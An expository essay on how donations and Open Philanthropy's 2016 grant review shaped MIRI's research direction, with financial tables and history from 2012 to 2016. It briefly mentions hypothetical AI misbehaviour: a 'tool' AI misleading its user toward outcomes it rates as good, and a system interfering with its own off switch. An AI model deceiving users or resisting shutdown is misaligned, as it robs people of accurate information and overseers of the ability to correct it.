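# How funding shaped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's choice of research

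## MIRI, its research programs and its finances

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. For most of its existence it did technical research, much of it pure mathematics, on how to build such a system without causing a catastrophe. It changed direction several times, adding work on machine learning in 2016, turning in 2017 to research that it mostly kept private, giving that up in 2020, and later putting public communication and policy first. Its income also changed sharply, from under $2 million in 2015 to more than $25 million in 2021, which raises the question of how far money drove these choices.

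Two funding episodes matter most. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed MIRI's mathematical research and gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the work. MIRI took up machine learning that same year, and the funder's skepticism may have led it to do so. In 2017 and 2018 MIRI raised far more than ever before, as it was starting research whose results its donors would mostly not see.

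Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The organization moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and took its present name in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser ran it from 2011 to 2015 and Nate Soares from 2015 to 2023, when Malo Bourgon took over. Yudkowsky is still its head researcher.

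MIRI has always been small. By its own count, its research team grew from three people to six during 2015. Its total staff peaked in 2020. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the annual tax filing for US charities, reports about 28 employees for 2024. A single gift can matter a great deal to an organization this size. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 gift was more than a quarter of MIRI's spending in 2016.

### Who pays

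Individual donors, holders of cryptocurrency and a few foundations pay for nearly all of MIRI's work. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* counted 4,488 distinct donors between 2000 and late 2024, and named ten who had each given at least $500,000. Four of the ten are cryptocurrency investors or developers, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Three are institutions: Open Philanthropy, the Thiel Foundation and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The other three are individuals, including Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who has also chaired MIRI's board and so had a say in how the money was used.

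The smaller donors are loyal. MIRI calculated that in 2016 it kept 89% of its 2015 support, measured in dollars, compared with an average of 46% across a sample of US philanthropy. Cryptocurrency donations are much less steady. MIRI reported that they made up about 42% of contributions in 2017, a boom year, and 23% in 2018. This unsteadiness helps in working out cause and effect, because a gift whose size depends on the price of Ether is weak evidence of what the donor thought of MIRI's research plan.

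### The three research programs

The agent foundations agenda, MIRI's 2014 research plan, was its main research focus until 2016. It consists of mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner embedded in its world should reason, decide and trust its successors.

One of the problems MIRI has worked on is logical uncertainty. For example, a very distant decimal digit of π either is or isn't a 7, but if nobody has computed it, a probability of one in ten seems sensible. Standard probability theory rules out that answer because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs. In 2016 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant found an algorithm, logical induction, that assigns probabilities to such statements much as a market sets prices, so that no trader with limited computing time can exploit the prices indefinitely. MIRI considered it by far its largest advance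 on the problem.

The machine-learning agenda is the 2016 plan "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS), led by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. It set out eight problems in building safe systems that resemble present-day learning systems, and emphasized tolerating errors and specifying what a system should value. MIRI ran it alongside agent foundations, and its researchers moved to other projects during 2017.

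The 2017 research program consists of the new lines of work that MIRI began in earnest that year, which involved writing software as well as mathematics. MIRI has described only their themes, such as new low-level foundations for optimization and forms of cognition whose workings people could see. It made its research nondisclosed-by-default, meaning that results stay internal unless someone decides to release them. Agent foundations work continued through this period, and part of it stayed public.

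### Income, spending and reserves

Reserves are money in hand that is not yet spent. Runway is reserves divided by yearly spending: how long the organization could run with no new income. In its appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) expected to finish the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in the next:

$10 million ÷ $8 million a year = 1.25 years of runway.

MIRI aims for at least two years, which would have taken $16 million, so it set out to raise the missing $6 million.

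The table gives the same kind of figure for each year since 2013. The rows up to 2024 come from MIRI's Form 990 returns, via ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and the 2025 row comes from the audited accounts in MIRI's *Financial Statements*. Net assets (what MIRI owns minus what it owes) stand in for reserves. The last column divides net assets by spending in the year just ended, whereas MIRI's own calculation uses the budget for the year ahead.

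| Year | Income ($M) | Donations and grants ($M) | Spending ($M) | Net assets at year end ($M) | Runway (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 1.78 | 2.5 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 2.3 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 1.4 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 2.28 | 1.76 | 3.10 | 1.8 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 5.85 | 2.12 | 7.65 | 3.6 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 5.52 | 3.66 | 8.91 | 2.4 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 4.55 | 6.05 | 8.62 | 1.4 |
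| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 9.56 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 25.77 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 1.20 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 0.60 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.66 | 12.37 | 1.6 |

(In 2014 and 2021 donations exceed total income because MIRI lost money on assets it sold.)

MIRI's income was high in 2017, and its spending nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019. Income was far higher in 2021, but spending fell afterward. The 2025 row is out of date because large gifts in early 2026 helped to roughly triple the reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

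MIRI's annual reviews include its own totals for money raised, which agree with its tax returns to within half a percent for 2015 to 2017. The two totals differ by $5 for 2015, about $7,500 for 2016 and about $3,000 for 2017. MIRI attributes such differences to the way it tracks donations internally, but that hardly explains the $0.4 million gap for 2018, when the total was just over $5.1 million in the review and $5.5 million on the return. Spending for 2018 was higher in the review, at $3.75 million, than on the return, at $3.66 million. MIRI attributes this difference to the renovation of a new office, because accountants spread that cost over later years.

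The rows are also not fully comparable across years. In 2014 MIRI switched to accrual accounting, which records income when it is committed rather than when the cash arrives, so the 2013 row does not quite match the rest. The 2025 row uses audited income, which, unlike Form 990 income, includes unrealized gains (the rise in value of investments MIRI still holds). In 2024, audited income was $2.07 million and Form 990 income was $1.53 million. The difference is $558,000 in unrealized gains less about $28,000 in investment fees. Without unrealized gains, 2025 income was about $4.2 million.

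Because of the same gains and losses, the change in net assets does not equal income minus spending. In 2022 net assets fell by the year's deficit plus another $2.4 million, which would have paid for more than five months of work. In 2018 they ended $0.8 million lower than the year's surplus implies. Falling markets probably explain both differences.

At the end of 2024, $6.25 million of MIRI's $15.24 million was restricted, meaning that donors had set conditions on when or how MIRI could spend it. Nearly all of the restricted money was restricted only by date, and it became available during 2025. Without the restricted money, MIRI's runway at the end of 2024 was 1.4 years rather than 2.3. MIRI told supporters at the time that it had "just over two years of reserves", so it was presumably counting the restricted money.

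### What money can change, and how to tell

Money can change which questions a research group studies, how many people study them, whom the group can hire, and whether it has to publish. These effects are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A funder can get a particular question studied by tying a grant to a project, though this does not always work. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity once awarded MIRI $75,000 for a project on corrigibility, which is roughly the problem of building systems that accept correction, but MIRI canceled the project because it could not fill the research post in time. A recipient can spend general support as it sees fit, but if it hopes for a second grant, it may still drift toward what the funder seems to like. This indirect influence is the kind at issue in 2016.

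Funding directly affects how many researchers MIRI can employ. In January 2016 MIRI estimated that growing to about ten full-time researchers would take close to $2 million a year by mid-2017. Funding also affects which people MIRI attracts. In 2018 MIRI used part of its unexpected income to pay interns more, and it believed this brought in people, especially engineers, whom it would otherwise have struggled to recruit.

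Publication is the least obvious of the four. A group that depends on competitive grants usually has to show papers to win the next one, but a group can withhold its results for a while if it has three years of reserves or donors who trust its account of its work.

MIRI wrote in its review of 2018 that its new research directions "benefit a lot more from a larger team" than its older work did. So money that only pays for more staff can still shift MIRI's choice of questions toward those that benefit from a larger team, and this influence would not appear in the conditions of a grant.

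For each period, three tests help to separate influence from coincidence. The first is whether the money or the decision came first. If MIRI chose a direction before the money arrived, the money probably did not cause the choice, though it may have set the scale of the work, and MIRI may have planned around money it expected. The second is what the decision-makers said at the time, which deserves more weight than what they said years later. The third is what happened to the work when funding changed. If research shrinks while reserves are near their peak, a shortage of funds is a poor explanation.

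The evidence for the second test comes mostly from MIRI's own fundraising appeals and annual reviews, which it wrote partly to persuade donors. Donors like to hear that their gifts made a difference, so MIRI had reason to say that money let it grow faster. It had much less reason to say that it had picked a research question to please a funder, so its silence on that point is weak evidence that it never did so.

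The record is also uneven. MIRI ran no fundraisers between 2019 and 2025, so there are no appeals from its richest years. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI employee acknowledged that the organization does not publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget, but said this was not because of secrecy about dangerous research. The tax returns and audited accounts are more reliable, but they show amounts and not motives. There are fewer outside accounts of MIRI's research, and MIRI's staff reviewed one of the most important, Open Philanthropy's page on its 2016 grant, before publication.

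## 2012 to 2015: an early critic, the turn to research, and growth plans tied to donations

In early 2012 MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, and besides doing research it taught courses in rationality and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Readers kept asking GiveWell, a charity evaluator, whether the institute deserved their money. On 11 May GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, advised against donating in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a GiveWell program, so MIRI's response to him in 2012 and 2013 bears on how it might have responded to him as a funder.

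### Karnofsky's critique

MIRI's research goal at the time was a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning a way to give a superhumanly intelligent system goals that would be good for people. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if someone switched on such a system, even if the theory looked perfect and a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the argument that the system's goals were safe. He thought a small error in the goals, the proof or the system's model of the world would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

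He also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer design, a "tool" that calculates which action would best serve some purpose and explains the result to a person, who can ignore it. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car, and Karnofsky argued that a far more intelligent program could work the same way. An "agent" would carry out the action itself. He complained that MIRI assumed advanced AI would be an agent and had published almost nothing explaining why. He had already made the argument to the donor Jaan Tallinn, in an exchange the two made public (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011).

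His remaining objection was that the theory might never matter. Specialized programs could change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in advance would be useless. He thought there was an over 90% chance that MIRI's idea of Friendliness would end up meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Much of the rest concerned the organization. Karnofsky wrote that MIRI had few impressive endorsements, avoided tests of its competence, and believed without good evidence that its staff were unusually rational. Its staff published little and seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or theory. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed them the year before, the president, Michael Vassar, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on subjects such as diet. MIRI had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget.

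Karnofsky concluded from both halves of the critique that MIRI should have some funding, but less than it had. He suggested that donors who cared about human extinction put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later, and announce that they were saving it for organizations working on the problem. He thought this would serve MIRI's mission better than a donation, if only by giving MIRI an incentive to improve. He rejected the argument, which supporters often made to him, that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was tiny.

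### What MIRI accepted

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, read a draft before publication and agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or ones MIRI had never answered clearly in writing. In his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he accepted that MIRI's arguments were often vague, that it lacked strong endorsements and that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality. He didn't accept the objections to Friendly AI theory or the advice to withhold money.

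Yudkowsky responded only to the argument about tool AI. He left open whether a tool might be the best design, but argued that building one would take nearly the same expertise. A program that selects its reports for accuracy may favor predictions that come true because people believe them. If it instead selects reports for their results, it may mislead the user into doing what it rates as good. Someone would have to foresee such failures in the mathematics, and MIRI wanted to develop that skill. He also noted that leading AI researchers had proposed many different solutions, and so argued that MIRI had not been negligent in leaving this one undiscussed.

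Muehlhauser partly attributed MIRI's low research output to a lack of money. He wrote that until very recently there had not been enough interest or funding to start a Friendly AI team, which would need "at least a few million dollars a year" and a supply of exceptional mathematicians. MIRI had built a movement first to attract the money and the mathematicians.

MIRI's staff disagreed publicly about how much its recent improvements had depended on money. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one staff member, evidently Yudkowsky, said the improvements could not have happened without higher funding. Muehlhauser replied that many had cost very little and that a beginner's handbook on nonprofits recommended them. Yudkowsky then narrowed his claim, saying that only because MIRI had enough money to take such risks had it been able to keep going and to pay Muehlhauser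 to stay before anyone knew he would run it. An outside audit, however, did have to wait for donations, and Muehlhauser offered to reserve gifts for one if donors asked him to.

### The turn to mathematics

Eleven months after the critique, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had handed rationality training to a separate organization, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and Singularity University had acquired the Summit. The shift looks like an answer to Karnofsky, who had complained that MIRI's activities did not match its goals.

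But MIRI had planned much of its turn to research before the critique. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), dated nine months earlier, listed solving open problems in Friendly AI theory as the first of three core strategies. MIRI also wanted to spin off rationality training so that it could concentrate on that research. If fundraising held steady, Yudkowsky was to finish his books on rationality and return to Friendly AI. With another $500,000 a year, MIRI would hire two more researchers and could also afford research workshops, among other things. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2013) told supporters that becoming a mathematical research institute had been the goal "for roughly a decade".

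The 2011 plan doesn't fully explain the turn to research, because its priorities for the next year or so included outreach and the Summit, which MIRI described as a growing source of funds. The decision to cut outreach came later, from planning between January and March 2013 that drew on advice from more than twenty outsiders.

MIRI explained its reasons at length and did not mention Karnofsky. It doubted the value of more outreach, and said that groups at Oxford and Cambridge could do it with a prestige that MIRI lacked. It also said that good research on strategy was hard to buy because few people could do it. Mathematics was easier to pass to outsiders, it argued, because a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

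That result came from a workshop that MIRI held for four people in November 2012. Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano, a visiting researcher, and his colleagues found a partial way around this by assigning probabilities to such sentences instead. MIRI hoped the result would help with a related obstacle to self-improving AI. A system that reasons by formal proof has trouble showing that a successor using the same methods can be trusted. MIRI found the workshop "surprisingly productive" and planned more, at about $5,000 each.

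Money was at most a minor cause of MIRI's turn to research. MIRI had said in 2012 that a Friendly AI team would cost a few million dollars a year, but it made mathematics its priority in a year when it spent $0.7 million, by running cheap workshops instead of hiring a large team. It called itself "somewhat funding limited" in hiring researchers, but gave more weight to wanting to learn from the workshops how best to produce the research before it hired them.

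Karnofsky's influence is harder to rule out. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky wrote that the broader MIRI's mission was, the more impressive it would have to be, and that a group with a narrow mission could more easily show results. MIRI narrowed its mission the next year. His critique may well have sped up both this change and the management repairs Muehlhauser had already begun. But it can't explain why MIRI chose Friendly AI theory, which Karnofsky considered the part of its work most likely to be irrelevant or harmful.

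The turn to research did not win Karnofsky over either. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript of a meeting he called that October with two scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic). Karnofsky began by saying that the three of them often thought MIRI's strategy was bad. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. When MIRI argued for designing safety in from the start, it seemed to think that systems built from learned, statistical parts would necessarily be dangerous, which Amodei doubted.

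Muehlhauser told them that at the beginning of 2013 he had come to favor technical research over strategy research. He thought he could learn some things about strategy only by trying to solve the technical problems, and that technical work attracted more able people. He also said that the quickest route to general AI was probably a clumsy assembly of machine learning and other specialized programs. MIRI nevertheless continued its mathematical research. Karnofsky's circle was already arguing for attention to machine learning three years before Open Philanthropy's first grant. No grant was on offer at the time, and the argument alone didn't change MIRI's research.

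### Who paid

MIRI's largest gifts of this period came after the turn. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) covers the twelve months from March 2013, so that it takes in the whole winter fundraiser:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Other individuals and their employers' matching gifts | $690,000 |
| Donated goods or services (Investling) | $89,000 |
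| Affinity card and similar schemes | $5,000 |
| Grants | $0 |

McCaleb created Ripple, the payment network that uses the cryptocurrency XRP, and his gift made up about a third of the total. In *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, Muehlhauser said that he had decided late in 2013 that MIRI should accept XRP and had asked McCaleb for advice. McCaleb replied that he had been thinking of giving some. The gift's dollar value was uncertain. By late March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of the XRP for $227,000. At that rate, the whole gift would have brought in about $900,000.

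Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave by matching other people's donations. In the winter of 2013 he matched gifts dollar for dollar and added three dollars for every dollar from "new large donors", people who had previously given less than $5,000 and now gave or pledged at least that much. Under the rules in *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013), a pledge of six monthly payments counted in full, so a person could qualify with $834 a month. Donors finished the drive three weeks early. The terms rewarded MIRI for finding new supporters, regardless of what it researched. Karnofsky had wondered whether Thiel backed MIRI mainly for the Summit, but Thiel kept giving after MIRI sold the event.

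MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they gave, and about 35 replied. About half mentioned the new technical research and its results, so the turn to research probably helped to raise money. But 21 of the 35 or so had first come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's online essays, and four more through his Harry Potter fan fiction. Another supporter, in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), said that his decision to give depended heavily on MIRI's connection with Less Wrong, the online community that grew up around those essays. MIRI therefore also had a good financial reason to keep writing for those readers.

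Karnofsky's advice to withhold money did no visible damage to MIRI's fundraising, which grew by about 75% from 2012 to 2013. MIRI warned that the comparison was rough because its 2012 finances had included the Summit and CFAR. Tallinn, who had heard the tool argument in 2011, still gave $100,000.

For 2014, MIRI set a "stretch goal" of $1.7 million, mostly to expand its research. By then it had three full-time researchers and several candidates it would hire if it could afford to. It received $1.24 million in donations that calendar year.

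### Five targets for 2015

By the summer of 2015 Nate Soares was running MIRI, and far more people were paying attention to AI risk. Elon Musk had put $10 million into a grants program for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1.2 million. MIRI researchers had a share in four of the grants and led two. Soares opened a fundraiser with five targets and described what MIRI would do if it reached each one (Soares 2015). MIRI then had three researchers, and two more were due to start that summer.

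| Target | Research staff | Other plans |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | One to three researchers beyond the five | Continue all current work |
| $500,000 | Ten core researchers within the year | Side projects, such as hiring one or two specialists in type theory to build tools for studying how a system can verify its own reasoning |
| $1.5 million | Growth as fast as MIRI could sustain | A "research steward" who would spend significant time recruiting top mathematicians, more competitive job offers, specialists in relevant fields |
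| $3 million | Experiments in how to build the most effective team | Better equipment, specialized conferences, programming tournaments, a longer runway |
| $6 million | A second research team alongside the first | A different approach to the same problem |

MIRI would keep twelve months of runway at each of the first three funding levels. It planned to spend most of the extra money on growth and to start building reserves only at $3 million.

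Up to that point, more money would mostly have bought more people and better support for the existing research agenda. The type theorists would have added a specialty, but they would have worked on problems MIRI already cared about. Soares only promised a change in what MIRI studied if donations reached $6 million. He wrote that its technical agenda was "not the only approach available" and that MIRI would be thrilled to start a second team working from another angle. In its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI referred back to this interest in running several research programs at once and claimed to be carrying out the plan.

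The fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, MIRI's largest total up to then. It passed the second target but reached barely a tenth of the fifth target. Soares had dropped the usual donation matching, and the large donors who would normally have provided matching funds gave directly. If MIRI had strictly followed the plans it tied to each target, it would have stayed with one research program until it had several times as much money. Instead, it added the machine-learning agenda in 2016, when its total income was $2.36 million. The 2015 plan shows that MIRI was interested in a second approach before Open Philanthropy reviewed its work, but not which approach.

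### The hires of 2015

MIRI hired four researchers in 2015: Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. The research team grew from three to six rather than seven, presumably because Soares had moved from research to running the organization. LaVictoire was already familiar with MIRI's mathematics, since in 2013 MIRI had listed one of his papers among its examples of Friendly AI research.

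Five of the six people on the team at the end of the year were already at work or due to start when Soares announced the summer fundraiser, so it can have paid for only one addition that year. MIRI may, however, have made the earlier offers because it expected the money. The team also fell well short of the ten researchers Soares had tied to the $500,000 target, so money was probably not the only limit on hiring.

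Donations could still have changed MIRI's research indirectly through these appointments. If donors pay for a post, the new researcher's own interests can lead the organization to an agenda that no donor asked for. Something similar had happened with Muehlhauser, whom MIRI could afford to keep on before it had a clear role for him, and who then led the turn to mathematics. Taylor went on to lead the 2016 machine-learning agenda. Donations shaped that agenda in this way only if MIRI could not have hired her without the extra money, and if the agenda came from her and the other new researchers rather than from people already at MIRI.

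## 2016: Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research

In 2016, while considering a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy organized a formal review of these new researchers' work. Its program officer Nick Beckstead led the review. Open Philanthropy had long found MIRI's research hard to judge, because the work often did not fit any academic field and few outsiders knew the background.

### How the review worked

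MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that it considered especially noteworthy. All five belonged to what MIRI calls highly reliable agent design, which is part of its agent foundations agenda. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes this as the search for an agent that reliably pursues a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined.

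| Item | Problem | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | How a formal system can reason about systems like itself | 1 |
| "Optimal Predictors" (unpublished draft) | Estimating answers that are too costly to compute | 2 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Assigning probabilities that respect logical relations between claims | 2 |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Learning statistical patterns when answers arrive later and later | 2 |
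| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Doing both of the last two at once | 0 |

The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The reviews in the table total seven, so two of the eight may have worked together. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) also reviewed each of the first four items. Separately, the program officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The advisers then met with Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky for a day to discuss their findings.

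No outsider reviewed logical induction, the result MIRI thought most impressive. MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard it presented and reviewed it. Open Philanthropy also asked for the selection to favor newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute and to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped write.

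The advisers understood AI safety well, but they weren't neutral about how to pursue it. Steinhardt and Amodei had questioned MIRI's approach at the 2013 meeting. All four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on the safety of machine-learning systems, and Open Philanthropy was interested in funding related work.

### What the reviewers found

The paper on HOL (higher-order logic, a language for proofs that a computer can check) received the best reviews. It addresses MIRI's old problem of how a system that reasons by proof can trust its successor. This is difficult because, by Gödel's theorems, a sufficiently powerful consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked around this by assuming that certain enormous sets exist. If an inner system can prove a statement by assuming *n* such sets, the outer system can accept the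 statement by assuming *n* + 1. Each version can therefore check a successor that makes slightly weaker assumptions, for any number of generations fixed in advance.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world could immediately begin a project like Fallenstein and Kumar's, but noted that the two had not yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program. One adviser thought their paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work the adviser knew, but still rated it less promising than other safety research. The adviser expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

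The other two published papers did worse. "Inductive Coherence" describes an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical claims improve as it runs and respect some of the logical relations between the claims. One outside reviewer could not see why the chosen properties were the right ones. An adviser objected that the guarantee covers only the probabilities the algorithm eventually reaches, so with limited computing time it might still assign certainty to a claim it had not proved. This adviser preferred research like recent work on Q-learning, a method by which programs learn from rewards. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is, and had fixed the error.

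"Asymptotic Convergence" deals with predictions whose outcomes are revealed after growing delays. If the delays grow exponentially, only about log *T* outcomes are known after *T* steps, which is too few to tell which of several forecasters to trust. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore assumed that one forecaster already makes the best possible predictions, and built an algorithm whose predictions approach that forecaster's. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof but suspected it could be repaired. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

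Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially faster. The review covered a small sample weighted toward work by newer staff, so it is a poor measure of MIRI's work as a whole.

The advisers also generally didn't believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

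Open Philanthropy was less sure about the relevance of MIRI's research than about its progress. Some of its advisers thought a version of the research could have significant value if done well. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic, perhaps because he understood them better. The review did not cover the machine-learning agenda in depth, because MIRI had done very little work on it.

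### The size of the grant

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The highest figure would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, and Open Philanthropy would probably have committed to it for two years. It chose $500,000 to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs. It expected to give similar amounts to strong, but not the strongest, academic researchers in the field.

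Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the five papers. The advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work on the value alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system goals that match what people want. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organizations get started, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought its assessment might be wrong and that MIRI's research might improve, particularly through the new machine-learning agenda.

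The unfavorable review therefore cost MIRI up to $1 million a year, more than half of what it spent in 2016. This lost funding is the clearest effect of Open Philanthropy's skepticism. It limited how many people MIRI could hire but did not determine what they studied. MIRI (2016) announced the grant it did receive as support for both of its research agendas. The grant was MIRI's largest up to then and its second-largest contribution of any kind.

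MIRI could have continued at its existing size without Open Philanthropy's grant, at least for a while. Its budget was about $2 million a year, and at the time of the investigation it had $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve, enough for about 1.2 to 1.3 years. For 2016, it expected income of $1.6 million to $2 million without Open Philanthropy, and spending of $1.8 million to $2 million.

Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had an annual budget of $3 million to $4 million and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. He would put any additional money into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, on which MIRI hoped to spend $5 million.

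Two years of reserves on that budget would be $6 million to $8 million, about three times what MIRI had. It reached that level by the end of 2017. But it was starting a new research program at the time, and its spending later rose well above $4 million a year, so the 2016 figure did not permanently limit how much research it could usefully fund.

### The terms for renewal

Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year. It thought that its main doubts would take longer to settle, and that recurring support would help MIRI plan. After two years it expected to reassess MIRI in more depth, and would then probably need at least one of these:

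- a stronger case for the relevance of the agent foundations work, in a form that was easier to evaluate
- impressive results from the machine-learning agenda
- some new benefit of another kind.

These terms gave MIRI a reason to work on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had made clear that it believed safety research works best when closely combined with cutting-edge machine learning. But it was troubled that MIRI's researchers, except for Taylor, had so little hands-on experience, and so it was not confident that MIRI would do well in a field where many others were already working. MIRI could also keep the funder's support by making a better case for its mathematics, and logical induction helped it win a much larger grant in 2017.

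MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda in May, four months before the grant, so the grant's published terms cannot have prompted it, though earlier conversations with Open Philanthropy could have.

### What MIRI expected and how it replied

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares (2016) published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers. The table shows his predictions for the outside reviewers, whom he expected to be mostly indifferent ("meh").

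| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive, but untested in practice |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed (including the advisers) |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound, but not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little that was new, and gaps in the proofs |

Soares's prediction for the HOL paper was too pessimistic. He had said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. When one reviewer found gaps in the "Asymptotic Convergence" proof, Soares agreed that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. Otherwise the reviews were close to what he had predicted. MIRI acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable.

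MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that even if MIRI had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions. If that was right, the negative reviews were weak evidence against the work, but donors also could not use outside experts to check MIRI's opinion of itself. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, which included long conversations with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers.

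Yudkowsky gave a reason to distrust the reviewers' use of difficulty as a standard. In comments he wrote before the reviews, he said that progress in AI safety mostly meant understanding a problem more clearly. For example, a system may have an incentive to interfere with its own off switch, and realizing that nobody knows how to prevent this is already progress. He thought the eventual solution would probably have a simple core that reviewers would think they could have found themselves, and that a hard proof was often a sign that MIRI was still confused. By this standard, the reviewers' praise for the difficult HOL paper was weak evidence of its value. The weakness of his argument is that unimportant work can also look simple.

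Soares had a better reply about the two papers on probability. He agreed that neither was compelling alone, but had meant them to count as a single result. He had listed another paper as the fifth item, and thought there was at least a 40% chance that outsiders would rate it good. "Inductive Coherence" describes a method that respects logical relations, so that it never gives two mutually exclusive claims probabilities that add up to more than one. "Asymptotic Convergence" describes a method that learns patterns, such as how often each digit of π comes up. Surprisingly, the obvious ways of getting these two abilities conflict, and attempts to reconcile them had led to logical induction. One adviser had noticed the conflict and thought it might turn into something more exciting. Anyone could check this reply once MIRI had published logical induction.

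Soares traced the remaining disagreement about priorities mostly to two beliefs. He thought it would be much harder to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI people build first. He accepted that work like the Q-learning correction was worth doing, but expected existing machine-learning researchers to do it, so MIRI could add more elsewhere.

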